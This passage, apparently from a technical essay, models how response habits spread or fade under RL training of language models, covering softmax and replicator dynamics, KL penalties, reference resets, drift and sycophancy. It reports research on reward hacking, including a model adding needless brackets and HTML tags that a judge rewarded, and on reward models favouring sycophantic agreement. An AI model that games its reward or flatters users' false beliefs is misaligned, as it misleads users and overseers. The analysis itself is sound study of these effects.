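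The two rules also differ when the reward favours two habits equally. The replicator equation keeps their ratio constant, whereas the softmax rule gives the more common habit a larger push. Rad and colleagues prove for their model that, among equally correct kinds of response, the one with the highest starting probability eventually takes all the probability. For example, suppose two stock phrases start at 4 and 2 per cent, the reward favours both equally, and every other response counts as a single third kind. By the time the third kind has fallen to 1 per cent, the phrases are at about 66 and 33 per cent under the replicator equation, and about 96 and 3 per cent under the softmax rule. A phrase can therefore become nearly universal simply because the model already used it more than an equally rewarded substitute.

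To fix this, Mei and Osband weight each term of the gradient by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the advantage and on how surprising the response was. Rare responses that scored badly then contribute almost nothing, so they no longer pull down the average reward and make a mediocre dominant response look good. For the limiting version, which drops all responses with negative advantages, Mei and Osband prove that the time needed to escape the dominant option grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between its starting probability and the best option's.

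This method is of limited help with a simple two-way habit, because its time bound also includes a factor of 1/(1 − q), where q is the dominant response's starting probability. If the habit and its absence are the only two possibilities, 1 − q is the habit's own starting prevalence, so a habit that starts ten times rarer still has a bound more than ten times longer. The method removes the extra delay that bad alternatives cause, but it does not turn the softmax rule into the replicator equation.

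### Removing a common habit

The factor p(1 − p) is the same at 99.9 per cent prevalence as at 0.1 per cent. If a developer reverses the reward so that it disfavours a habit at 99.9 per cent prevalence, with the same g in the opposite direction, the softmax rule takes about 25,300 updates to bring the habit down to 50 per cent, and the replicator equation takes 691. Under both rules, the decline is slow while nearly every rollout shows the habit, because the habit's mean advantage is then close to zero and the rollouts without it, which have a large advantage, are too rare to contribute much.

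*Neural Replicator Dynamics* tests how quickly learners switch when the better action changes. In a coin-matching game, the learner earned 1 for matching its opponent and −1 otherwise. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. Softmax policy gradient and Hedge both learned to play heads, but softmax policy gradient was slower to switch to tails. Adding a third action that always lost made its regret (its shortfall compared with the best fixed action) grow in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's regret stayed constant.

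After the reversal, the softmax learner was still playing heads and losing nearly every round. Its average reward was therefore close to −1, the same as the reward for heads, so heads had almost no disadvantage. Tails had a large advantage but a tiny probability. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in policies that have concentrated on a poor action, which can happen because of a bad starting point or a change in the environment after training has converged.

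How a habit became common affects how hard it is to remove. Under the idealised softmax rule, reversing the sign of g retraces the same path at the same speed, so a habit that reinforcement learning raised from 10 to 95 per cent in 1,000 updates would need another 1,000 to return to 10 per cent. The rule also makes extreme prevalence slow to reach. With c = 0.04, halving the share of rollouts without the habit from 1 to 0.5 per cent takes about 2,500 updates, and the next halving takes 5,000. Under the replicator equation with s = 0.01, each halving takes about 70. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that, under the softmax rule, no constant step size makes the remaining shortfall shrink faster than in proportion to one over the number of updates. The habits that are hardest to remove are therefore likely to be those that reached near-certainty by another route,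 such as SFT on responses that nearly all contain them.

### What shared parameters change

All of these calculations give every kind of response its own logit. If a language model worked this way, it would learn impossibly slowly, because a habit such as a favourite metaphor appears in an enormous number of different responses, each with a minute probability. Rad and colleagues' equations imply that if the habit and its absence each came in 100 equally common forms, each with its own logit, the log-odds of the habit would rise 100 times more slowly than with a single form of each.

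A neural network avoids this because its responses share parameters, so an update that makes the metaphor more likely in one response usually makes it more likely in others. Reflection AI treats the habit as one option and its absence as another, which is reasonable only to the extent that updates carry over between responses in this way.

The network also shares its parameters across prompts. Let L(x) be the habit's log-odds on prompt x. Counting only the part of each update that the habit itself causes, the chain rule gives

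dL(x)/dt = η × Σ d(x′)·K(x, x′)·g(x′)·p(x′)(1 − p(x′))

where the sum runs over all training prompts x′, and d(x′) is how often each one appears. K(x, x′) measures how far the parameter change that raises the habit's log-odds on x′ also raises it on x. Mathematically, it is the inner product of the two gradients. With a separate logit for each response on each prompt, K would be zero between different prompts, and the equation would reduce to the softmax rule.

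Sharing between prompts can remove most of the slow start. Suppose the habit has a prevalence p of 0.1 per cent on one prompt and 50 per cent on another, with the same g and equal frequency in training. The first prompt's own data pushes the habit's log-odds there with a strength of p(1 − p), or about 0.001. The second prompt's data has a strength of 0.25. If 1 per cent of that carries over, it adds 0.0025, and the habit on the first prompt rises 3.5 times as fast as it would alone. A habit can spread quickly on prompts where the model almost never showed it if it was already common elsewhere in training. If K is negative, or if the reward disfavours the habit on the other prompts, the transfer slows or reverses the habit's growth.

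The average prevalence can also mislead. A habit with 10 per cent prevalence may appear in a tenth of the responses to every prompt, or in all the responses to a tenth of the prompts and in none of the others. In the first case, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for every prompt. In the second, it is zero for every prompt, and the reward cannot reinforce the habit because no group of rollouts contains responses both with and without it.

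Sharing parameters across prompts also affects the replicator equation. The algorithm in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* skips the softmax when it computes the gradient, which removes the extra factor of probability, but it still changes the shared parameters. The habit's log-odds on one prompt therefore depend on the reward for the habit on all the others, and need not follow a straight line. A natural gradient over all the parameters would correct some of this, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which takes a lot of computation, especially for large networks.

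Experiments suggest that the difference between the two rules persists in small networks. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* trained networks with two layers of 128 units on three card games, reversing the sign of all rewards twice during training. Its replicator-based algorithm adapted faster than softmax policy gradient in every game. Mei and Osband's results for their modified gradient were more mixed. They constructed a case with shared parameters and conflicting advantages in which it can settle on a suboptimal policy. On a task based on images of handwritten digits, however, it recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient.

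These networks are tiny compared with language models. Reflection AI's evidence comes from language models, and its equation was accurate enough to help forecast real runs. A κη fitted to a completed run includes the average effect of sharing. But a single constant cannot describe a habit that is rare on one type of prompt and common on another. In that case, the habit spreads faster on the first type, by an amount that depends on how much the two types have in common.

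## How far a habit spreads before the reference model holds it back

Without a KL penalty, a habit that the reward steadily favours keeps spreading until nearly every rollout shows it. With a KL penalty, the habit stops spreading when a further increase in its frequency would add as much to the penalty as to the reward.

### The limit with a fixed reference model

Suppose every response with the habit earns the same reward, and every response without it earns Δr less. Let p₀ be the habit's prevalence in the reference model. Nothing in the reward separates one response with the habit from another, so the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities and differs from the reference model only in the prevalence p. Apart from a constant, the objective is

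p·Δr − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The bracket is the KL divergence. Its slope with respect to p is L − L₀, the difference in log-odds between the policy and the reference model. At the optimum the slope of the whole expression is zero, which gives

L = L₀ + Δr/β

or, in odds,

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(Δr/β)

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference odds as the prior and the exponential as the weight of the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommends this interpretation for the whole method.

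Because β sits inside an exponential, moderate changes in it have large effects. The table shows a habit that starts at 1 per cent.

| β | Final prevalence when Δr = 0.1 | Gap needed to reach half of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 0.04 (*DeepSeekMath*'s value) | 11% | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 0.0046 |

The last column is β·ln(99), or about 4.6β. For a habit that starts at 0.1 per cent, the gap would be about 6.9β, so a habit ten times rarer needs a gap only 1.5 times as large. Being rare at the start holds a habit back far less here than it did in the waiting times under the softmax rule.

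*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of threshold in a small simulation. One group of responses had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1.0 but a lower probability in the reference model. The formula predicted a switch from the first group to the second at β = 0.132, and the trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

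GRPO weighs the penalty against advantages rather than raw rewards, so g, the reward gap in within-group standard deviations, replaces Δr. At β = 0.04, a habit with g = 0.02 would rise from 1 per cent to only 1.6 per cent, while one with g = 0.2 would reach 60 per cent. If responses within a group differ only in the habit, g is at least 2 and the habit's odds grow by a factor of at least e⁵⁰, so the penalty sets no practical limit, however small the original reward gap.

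### Comparison with mutation–selection balance

A KL penalty keeps a favoured habit from spreading to every response, much as mutation can keep a favoured variant from spreading to a whole population. In the biological case, called mutation–selection balance, a share p of the population carries a variant with selective advantage s, and a fraction u of carriers' offspring lose it to mutation each generation. Ignoring mutation in the other direction, the variant settles where its losses, u·p, equal its gains, s·p(1 − p). If u is smaller than s, a share u/s of the population then lacks the variant.

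Mutation and the penalty grow differently as a trait spreads. If mutation leaves 10 per cent of a population without the variant, doubling the selection coefficient s reduces that share to 5 per cent. Under the penalty, a habit that starts at 1 per cent reaches 90 per cent when the reward gap Δr is 6.8β, and doubling the gap leaves only 0.012 per cent of responses without the habit. Mutation removes a fixed fraction of carriers however common they are, whereas the penalty's pull on the log-odds grows only in proportion to how far the log-odds has moved. Under the softmax rule, the pulls of the penalty and the reward both almost vanish when the habit is very rare or nearly universal, while the effect of mutation does not.

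The likeness becomes exact for a different penalty. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, and adding it to the replicator equation gives

dp/dt = Δr·p(1 − p) + β(p₀ − p)

The last term has the same effect as mutation that replaces a fraction β of the population with random draws from the reference model per unit of time. If Δr = 0.1 and the habit starts at 1 per cent, it ends at 10 per cent for β = 0.1, 61 per cent for β = 0.04 and 90 per cent for β = 0.01. The penalty restrains a weakly favoured habit less than the usual one, but keeps a strongly favoured habit further from 100 per cent. This penalty may matter in practice, because GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated the forward divergence by accident.

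### Resetting the reference model

These limits assume the reference model stays fixed. Some trainers periodically replace it with the current policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the usual reason: the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, so the policy hardly changes. Resetting the reference model brings the term back to zero.

Each round then starts from the log-odds that the previous round reached, so after t complete rounds

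L = L₀ + t·Δr/β

If Δr equals β, the odds grow by a factor of e in each round. A habit that starts at 1 per cent rises to 2.7, 6.9, 16.9, 35.5 and then 60.0 per cent, passing one half in the fifth round. After ten rounds it reaches 99.6 per cent, the same as after a single run with a tenth of the penalty. With enough rounds, any positive Δr can bring the habit arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. If β = 0.1 and Δr = 0.01, the same habit takes 46 rounds to pass one half. The log-odds again rises linearly across rounds, as it does under steady selection, with each round as a generation and Δr/β as the selection coefficient.

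In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for the whole policy and present it as an advantage. With a fixed reference model, the policy can improve much only if the penalty is weak. Resetting the reference model allows a strong penalty, which makes each round easy to optimise, while good answers still become more common with each round. By the same arithmetic, a metaphor that the reward favours also becomes more common with each round.

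The rule assumes that every round reaches its optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that progress continues despite small errors, but the error they allow per round shrinks slightly faster than the inverse square of the number of rounds. They also show that training against a fixed reference model can take extremely long to reach its optimum. In their example, the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. The plain policy gradient first makes that response exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens at every penalty strength, so a real run may never reach the limit for a fixed reference model.

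*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also derives that resetting i times and dividing β by i lead to the same optimum. In the paper's experiments, however, the two gave different results. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a second, larger reward model as the judge. A one-billion-parameter model beat the comparison summaries 62.2 per cent of the time when trained with a fixed reference and 78.1 per cent of the time with resets, and no value of β closed the gap. Resets did not improve one of the four models (82.5 against 82.0 per cent). The researchers' explanation is that continuing to train after the reward levels off moves the policy to a region where the reward model is more accurate. If so, resets could let habits that the reward model truly favours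 spread further while making some of its errors less harmful. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it measured the quality of summaries and not how common any habit was.

Some recent training recipes omit the penalty, which removes the limit it places on how far a habit can spread. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. Without a penalty, a 0.5-billion-parameter model began to add unnecessary brackets and HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent without a penalty and rose to 55.5 per cent with one.

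### When rewards vary within each kind of response

Real reward models don't give every response with a habit the same score. Shapira and colleagues derive the optimum for the general case, with agreement with a user's false belief as their example. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.) Let h be 1 for responses with the habit and 0 for the rest. Their covariance theorem gives the change in prevalence as

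p − p₀ = Cov(h, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the reference model's responses and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over them. For a habit that is present or absent, this means that the odds grow by a factor of m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among responses with the habit and m₀ the average among the others. If the two kinds have the same distribution of rewards, shifted by Δr, the factor is exp(Δr/β) again, so the simple formula doesn't need identical rewards.

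When the penalty is strong, the change is approximately p₀(1 − p₀)Δr/β. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model already confident in its own answer has almost no sycophancy to amplify, because p₀(1 − p₀) is then close to zero. This holds only when the penalty is strong. Under a weak penalty, a rare habit can still become pervasive, as in the table, where the rate climbs from 1 to 99.6 per cent.

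A weak penalty also gives more influence to rare, very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which this makes a habit less common even though it earns more on average. Every response with the habit earns 1, while responses without it earn 3 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, so the habit earns 0.97 more on average. Starting from 50 per cent of responses, the habit rises to 70 per cent at β = 1 but falls to 3 per cent at β = 0.25, because the initially rare responses that earn 3 become the most common.

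A version of the theorem also holds for best-of-N sampling. Let U be a response's reward quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. Choosing the best of N multiplies the probability of each response by N·Uᴺ⁻¹, so the change in prevalence is N·Cov(h, Uᴺ⁻¹). For N = 8, a response at the median becomes one-sixteenth as likely and one at the top becomes 8 times as likely. However large the reward gap, a response's probability can grow by at most a factor of N. Even if responses with the habit always outscored the rest, best-of-eight sampling would raise the habit's prevalence from 1 per cent to only 7.7 per cent, and raising it above 50 per cent would take 69 samples.

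### From annotators' choices to sycophancy

To find out when annotators' choices produce a reward gap, Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, then average these over all the pairs. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward gap.

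A small bias can make a habit pervasive if β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference model, is low enough. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 52 per cent of the time whenever only one response in a pair agrees with the user. The reward gap between agreeing and not agreeing is then ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. If 1 per cent of the reference model's responses agree, optimization would raise that share to 6.9 per cent with β = 0.04 and to 96.8 per cent with β = 0.01.

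Winning most comparisons does not guarantee a positive mean gap, though. Suppose 95 per cent of agreeing responses win 60 per cent of their comparisons, and the other 5 per cent win only one in ten thousand. Annotators prefer agreement in 57 per cent of pairs, but the mean gap is −0.075 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

Real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When they don't fit, Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting annotators' choices on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. This bound is weak for small biases. With δ = 0.1, an average error of one percentage point lowers the bound by 0.11, which is more than the gap of 0.08 in the example.

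Their experiments used factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or an objection such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them with open reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer.

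The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is a fair test of the sign of the effect because the gaps came from other models' responses. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain. Different instructions produced the two sets of responses, so the reward models may have been scoring tone as well as agreement, a problem that Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. They also found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before it, but one such comparison isn't enough to establish that the measured gaps caused the increase.

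They propose the smallest correction that stops the amplification: subtract a constant λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = β·ln(m₁/m₀)

if that is positive, and zero otherwise. When the two kinds differ only by a shift of Δr, λ is simply Δr. The corrected optimum has the same rate of agreement as the reference model, and among all policies that do not exceed that rate it is the closest to the uncorrected optimum in KL divergence. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a separate λ for each prompt would be expensive, so they also derive a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not train a model with either version.

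### Rewards that favour typical answers

A reward may also favour whatever the reference model was already likely to write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and express it as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the response's real quality, π_ref(y) its probability in the reference model and α the strength of the bias. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy is then

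π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

An ordinary reward gap adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Typicality bias instead raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which widens existing differences. If two equally good jokes have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, those probabilities become 69 and 31 per cent when α equals β, and 88 and 12 per cent when α is four times β.

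The power applies to the probability of each individual response, so it favours stock phrases over varied ones. If a model tells one fixed joke 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks from 100 different jokes with equal probability, setting α equal to β raises the fixed joke's share to 98 per cent.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. Raters found the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more predictable.

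These values also can't go straight into the exponent, because they describe the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If every response were 200 tokens long and the reward used the same units as the ratings, an α of 0.57 would become about 0.003. The exponent would then be 1.07 at β = 0.04, the penalty used in *DeepSeekMath*, and 3.85 at β = 0.001. On this rough conversion, typicality bias barely matters at *DeepSeekMath*'s penalty but matters a great deal when the penalty is very weak.

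Other work suggests that typicality bias is at most one of several causes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) agrees that more preference data would not remove it, but reports that some models are more diverse than the human text they should match. In some model families, diversity shrinks most during SFT, before any reward is used. A habit can also come directly from training data. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

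A different prompt can still draw out less typical answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several responses along with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. The probabilities may not be necessary, since simply asking for all the answers worked about as well in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026).

### Whether the objective itself favours a few answers

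Mode collapse means that a model gives only a few of the many good answers available. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, under common training settings, even perfect optimisation produces mode collapse. If two answers are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times more likely. If their rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model for any β. A weaker penalty therefore never makes a correct but unusual answer more likely relative to an equally correct common one.

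The optimum gives a positive probability to every response that the reference model can produce, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is zero for any practical purpose, so the policy can still collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because these probabilities are positive.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a different objection. It attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and says the KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure. The formula supports this, since the concentration becomes more extreme as β shrinks. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is about the reward, reference model and penalty together, although their title seems to point to the penalty as the cause. They too find that a stronger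 penalty preserves more variety when rewards differ.

Their main language-model experiment shows more collapse than their theory predicts. They asked a three-billion-parameter model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. With equal rewards, the optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. The runs that settled on 2 are especially hard to reconcile with this optimum, under which 1 would have stayed the more likely answer. The softmax rule's larger push for the more common answer could explain the runs that ended at 1, and chance could explain those that ended at 2.

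GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards. It gives every answer above a quality threshold the reward of one common good answer, plus β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than that answer in the reference model. The optimum then gives all good answers the same probability, and in the number experiment many runs came close to an even split. On open-ended chat prompts, ordinary GRPO left the average number of distinct kinds of answer almost unchanged, at 3.96 compared with 4.01 before training, while the two versions of the remedy raised it to 4.14 and 4.62. GRPO increased the variety of wording but reduced the variety of meaning, so whether that model collapsed depends on which kind of variety is measured.

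## Habits that spread by chance

Chance can make a habit common even when the reward doesn't favour it, and can suppress a habit that the reward favours. In a breeding population, the balance between chance and selection depends on the population size multiplied by the selection coefficient. In a policy, it depends on the reward gap, the number of rollouts per update and the size of each step.

### The chance that a favoured variant takes over

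In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an approximate formula for the probability that a new variant eventually reaches fixation. For a population of N individuals with one copy of the gene each, of whom only one carries the new variant, the probability is

(1 − exp(−2s)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

where s is the selection coefficient. As s approaches zero, this becomes 1/N, the neutral variant's starting frequency. The table uses N = 1,000.

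| Selection coefficient, s | Ns | Chance of fixation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | −1 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.23% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.0% |

With s = 0.001, the favoured variant is only 2.3 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and a variant with an equally small disadvantage still takes over about a third as often as a neutral one. Selection outweighs drift once Ns is well above 1. The denominator is then close to 1, so the chance of fixation is about 2s regardless of population size.

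Even with an advantage of 1 per cent (s = 0.01), 98 out of 100 favoured variants disappear. A variant's first carrier leaves no offspring about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if the variant is neutral. The advantage hardly matters while there are only a few carriers, and most variants never get past that stage. A variant that reached 100 copies would have an 86 per cent chance of fixation.

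Drift is also slow in large populations. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2010) gives the standard result that a neutral variant starting from a single copy takes about 2N generations on average to reach fixation, if it reaches it at all. In this example, that is 2,000 generations.

### Drift in a policy

A policy drifts less than a Wright–Fisher population because each update moves it only a small part of the way towards what it sampled. If a population's frequency moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the sample each generation, the variance due to drift would be 10,000 times smaller, as if the population were 10,000 times larger. *How individuals change language* (Blythe and Croft, 2021) uses a model of language change in which speakers also make partial changes, keeping some of their existing usage and taking the rest from someone else.

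A similar calculation gives the effective population size of a policy, Ne. It is an idealisation made for this comparison and not a published result. Suppose a policy has two kinds of response, with and without a habit, and one adjustable number, the habit's log-odds L. Each update uses B rollouts. The habit adds Δr to the reward, and everything else gives the rewards a standard deviation of σ, which is much larger than Δr. If hᵢ is 1 for rollouts with the habit and 0 for the others, a policy-gradient step changes the log-odds by

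ΔL = (η/B) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(hᵢ − p)

where r̄ is the average reward. The average of this change is the selection coefficient, s = ηΔr·p(1 − p). Its variance is approximately η²σ²p(1 − p)/B. Since a small change in L changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, the variance of the change in prevalence is η²σ²[p(1 − p)]³/B. In a Wright–Fisher population it would be p(1 − p)/Ne. Setting the two equal gives

Ne = B / (η²σ²[p(1 − p)]²)

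and multiplying by s gives

Ne·s = BΔr / (ησ²·p(1 − p))

For GRPO, which standardises rewards, σ is about 1 and g replaces Δr. The step size η here is in log-odds, so it is not comparable to a neural network's learning rate.

With B = 512, η = 0.1, σ = 1 and p = 0.5, the policy drifts like a population with an effective size (Ne) of about 819,000. A reward gap of 0.01 gives Ne·s = 205, so selection is much stronger than drift. The two are about equally strong, with Ne·s = 1, when the gap is 0.00005.

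Selection and noise both slow down by the same factor, p(1 − p), when the habit is rare or nearly universal. This factor therefore affects how long the outcome takes but not which outcome is more likely. If the habit starts at 50 per cent, its chance of reaching 99 per cent before it falls to 1 per cent is

1 / (1 + 99⁻ᶜ), where c = 2BΔr/(ησ²)

For a gap of 0.00005, the chance is 91 per cent. The next table shows how the chance changes with batch size and step size for a gap of 0.001.

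| Rollouts per update, B | Step size, η | Ne·s at p = 0.5 | Chance of reaching 99% before 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 | 20 | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 99.7% |
| 512 | 1 | 2.0 | 99.1% |
| 64 | 1 | 0.26 | 64% |

Larger batches and smaller steps allow weaker biases to outweigh chance. A developer who increases the batch size to make training more stable also makes the policy respond more reliably to slight biases in the reward, including unwanted ones.

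These are probabilities for the eventual outcome, and a training run may end long before then. With the settings of the first row, 1,000 updates of pure drift would scatter a habit's prevalence by only about 1.7 percentage points around 50 per cent. The effect of a bias exceeds this scatter after roughly σ²/(BΔr²p(1 − p)) updates, which is 78 for a gap of 0.01 and over three million for a gap of 0.00005. This number does not depend on the step size, because smaller steps reduce the effects of selection and drift equally over a fixed number of updates. Smaller steps therefore make a weak bias more likely to prevail over drift only if training also continues for longer.

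A language model probably drifts more than this calculation suggests. The same parameters produce all of its responses, so noise in the updates for unrelated features and prompts also moves the habit's log-odds.

### Loss and fixation in a policy

Drift threatens new variants most when they are rare, but it hardly affects a policy's rare habits. With the same settings, a habit at 0.1 per cent prevalence has an Ne of about 51 billion, because it appears in so few rollouts that the updates barely change it. The finding that most favoured variants disappear therefore does not carry over to policies. The softmax rule, rather than drift, holds back a rare habit by making it grow slowly at first.

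About 60 per cent of batches of 512 rollouts would contain no examples of this habit, but unlike a genetic variant with no carriers, it can reappear in a later batch. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proves a related limit for a continuous-time version of the algorithm. An option's logit is unlikely to fall much below minus the logarithm of the training time, because updates to the option become negligible once its probability is tiny.

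A habit can still effectively disappear. If it appears in one in a million rollouts, a policy that generates 512 rollouts per update produces it about once every 2,000 updates. Sampling rules that exclude the least likely tokens, such as the one Reflection AI used for Beam, can prevent it from appearing at all.

Fixation is also less final, because the alternatives still have some probability and fine-tuning on examples without the habit can make them common again. Reversing the reward works slowly, however, because a group whose rollouts all share the habit gives no signal about it. With groups of 16, this happens in 85 per cent of groups when the habit's prevalence is 99 per cent, and in 98 per cent of groups when it is 99.9 per cent.

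### Policies that commit to the worse option

Some learning rules can settle permanently on an option with a lower reward. Chung, Thomas and colleagues showed this in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) with two options whose rewards were always 1 and 0. Their learner used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled option. It also subtracted a baseline, a number meant to represent an ordinary reward, which they deliberately set to −1. Both rewards were above this baseline, so sampling either option made it more likely to be chosen again. In 100 runs of 200 steps each, the policy settled on the worse option in 5, 14 or 22 per cent of runs, with the percentage rising as the step size increased.

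The policy can become stuck because each choice of the worse option raises that option's log-odds by at least a fixed amount. If the policy keeps choosing it, the better option's probability shrinks geometrically. The chances of picking the better option at each future step then add up to a finite number, so there is a positive probability that the policy never picks it again. Ordinary policy gradient takes smaller steps as an option's probability approaches 1. The better option's probability then falls only in proportion to 1/n after n steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the policy is certain to try the better option again.

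This failure depends on the direction of the updates as well as their variance. In a problem with three options that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that produced the same variance, one above and one below the baseline with the least variance. All 15 runs plotted with the higher baseline reached the best option, while some runs with the lower one settled on the second-best. An effective population size measures only variance, so it would be the same in both cases.

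GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, so a rollout does not receive a positive advantage just because the policy sampled it. The group mean estimates the policy's expected reward, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using this expected reward as the baseline can ensure that even the natural policy gradient reaches the best option.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the ordinary softmax policy gradient eventually finds the best option when the learning rate is small, although convergence can be very slow from a bad starting policy. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate. In theory, drift therefore cannot make the worse of two habits permanent under this rule, but it can delay the better one for far longer than any training run lasts.

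How much reward the policy loses in the meantime depends on the learning rate. For two options, one sample per update and rewards with variance 1, Lattimore proves that the total loss grows only logarithmically with training time if the learning rate is smaller than the reward gap. Jia and Ouyang (2026) find the same threshold for general noise, η < Δr/σ², in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*. In the calculation above, this corresponds to c > 1, or Ne·s > 2 at a prevalence of 50 per cent. The rough rule from population genetics therefore agrees closely with the proved condition for policy gradients.

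Chance has more influence when there are many options. Lattimore constructs a case with two nearly equal options and many much worse ones. As the bad options lose probability, the two good ones gain it, but unless the learning rate is very small, random differences between the good ones grow. By the time the bad options are negligible, one good option has nearly all the probability, and it may be the slightly worse one. Preventing this may require a learning rate as small as the square of the reward gap. A gap of 0.01 would then require a rate on the order of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Lattimore also proves a discrete-time guarantee with a similarly strict limit on the learning rate in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026).

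Jia and Ouyang prove logarithmic growth for learning rates up to 2Δr/(dσ²), where d is the number of options. This result is compatible with Lattimore's example because their bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with d, and d increases with the length of training in the example.

The softmax rule can amplify a small lead that a phrase gains by chance, so different phrases could become the most common in two runs with the same reward.

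### Training on random rewards

If rewards are random, any consistent change in a habit must come from something other than the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 assigned at random. They used groups of 16 rollouts and no KL penalty. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

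The model's use of Python code changed especially clearly. Before training, 65 per cent of its solutions included code. The model could not execute this code, so it predicted the output instead. Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. The model's answers were right about 61 per cent of the time with code and at most 35 per cent without it, so the increase in code use could explain much of the gain in accuracy.

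Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping. Their trainer took eight gradient steps on each collection of rollouts, so after the first step the policy was no longer the one that had written them. Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the rollout was written:

- If the ratio is above 1.2, the trainer ignores positive advantages for that token but still applies negative ones.
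- If the ratio is below 0.8, the trainer ignores negative advantages but still applies positive ones.

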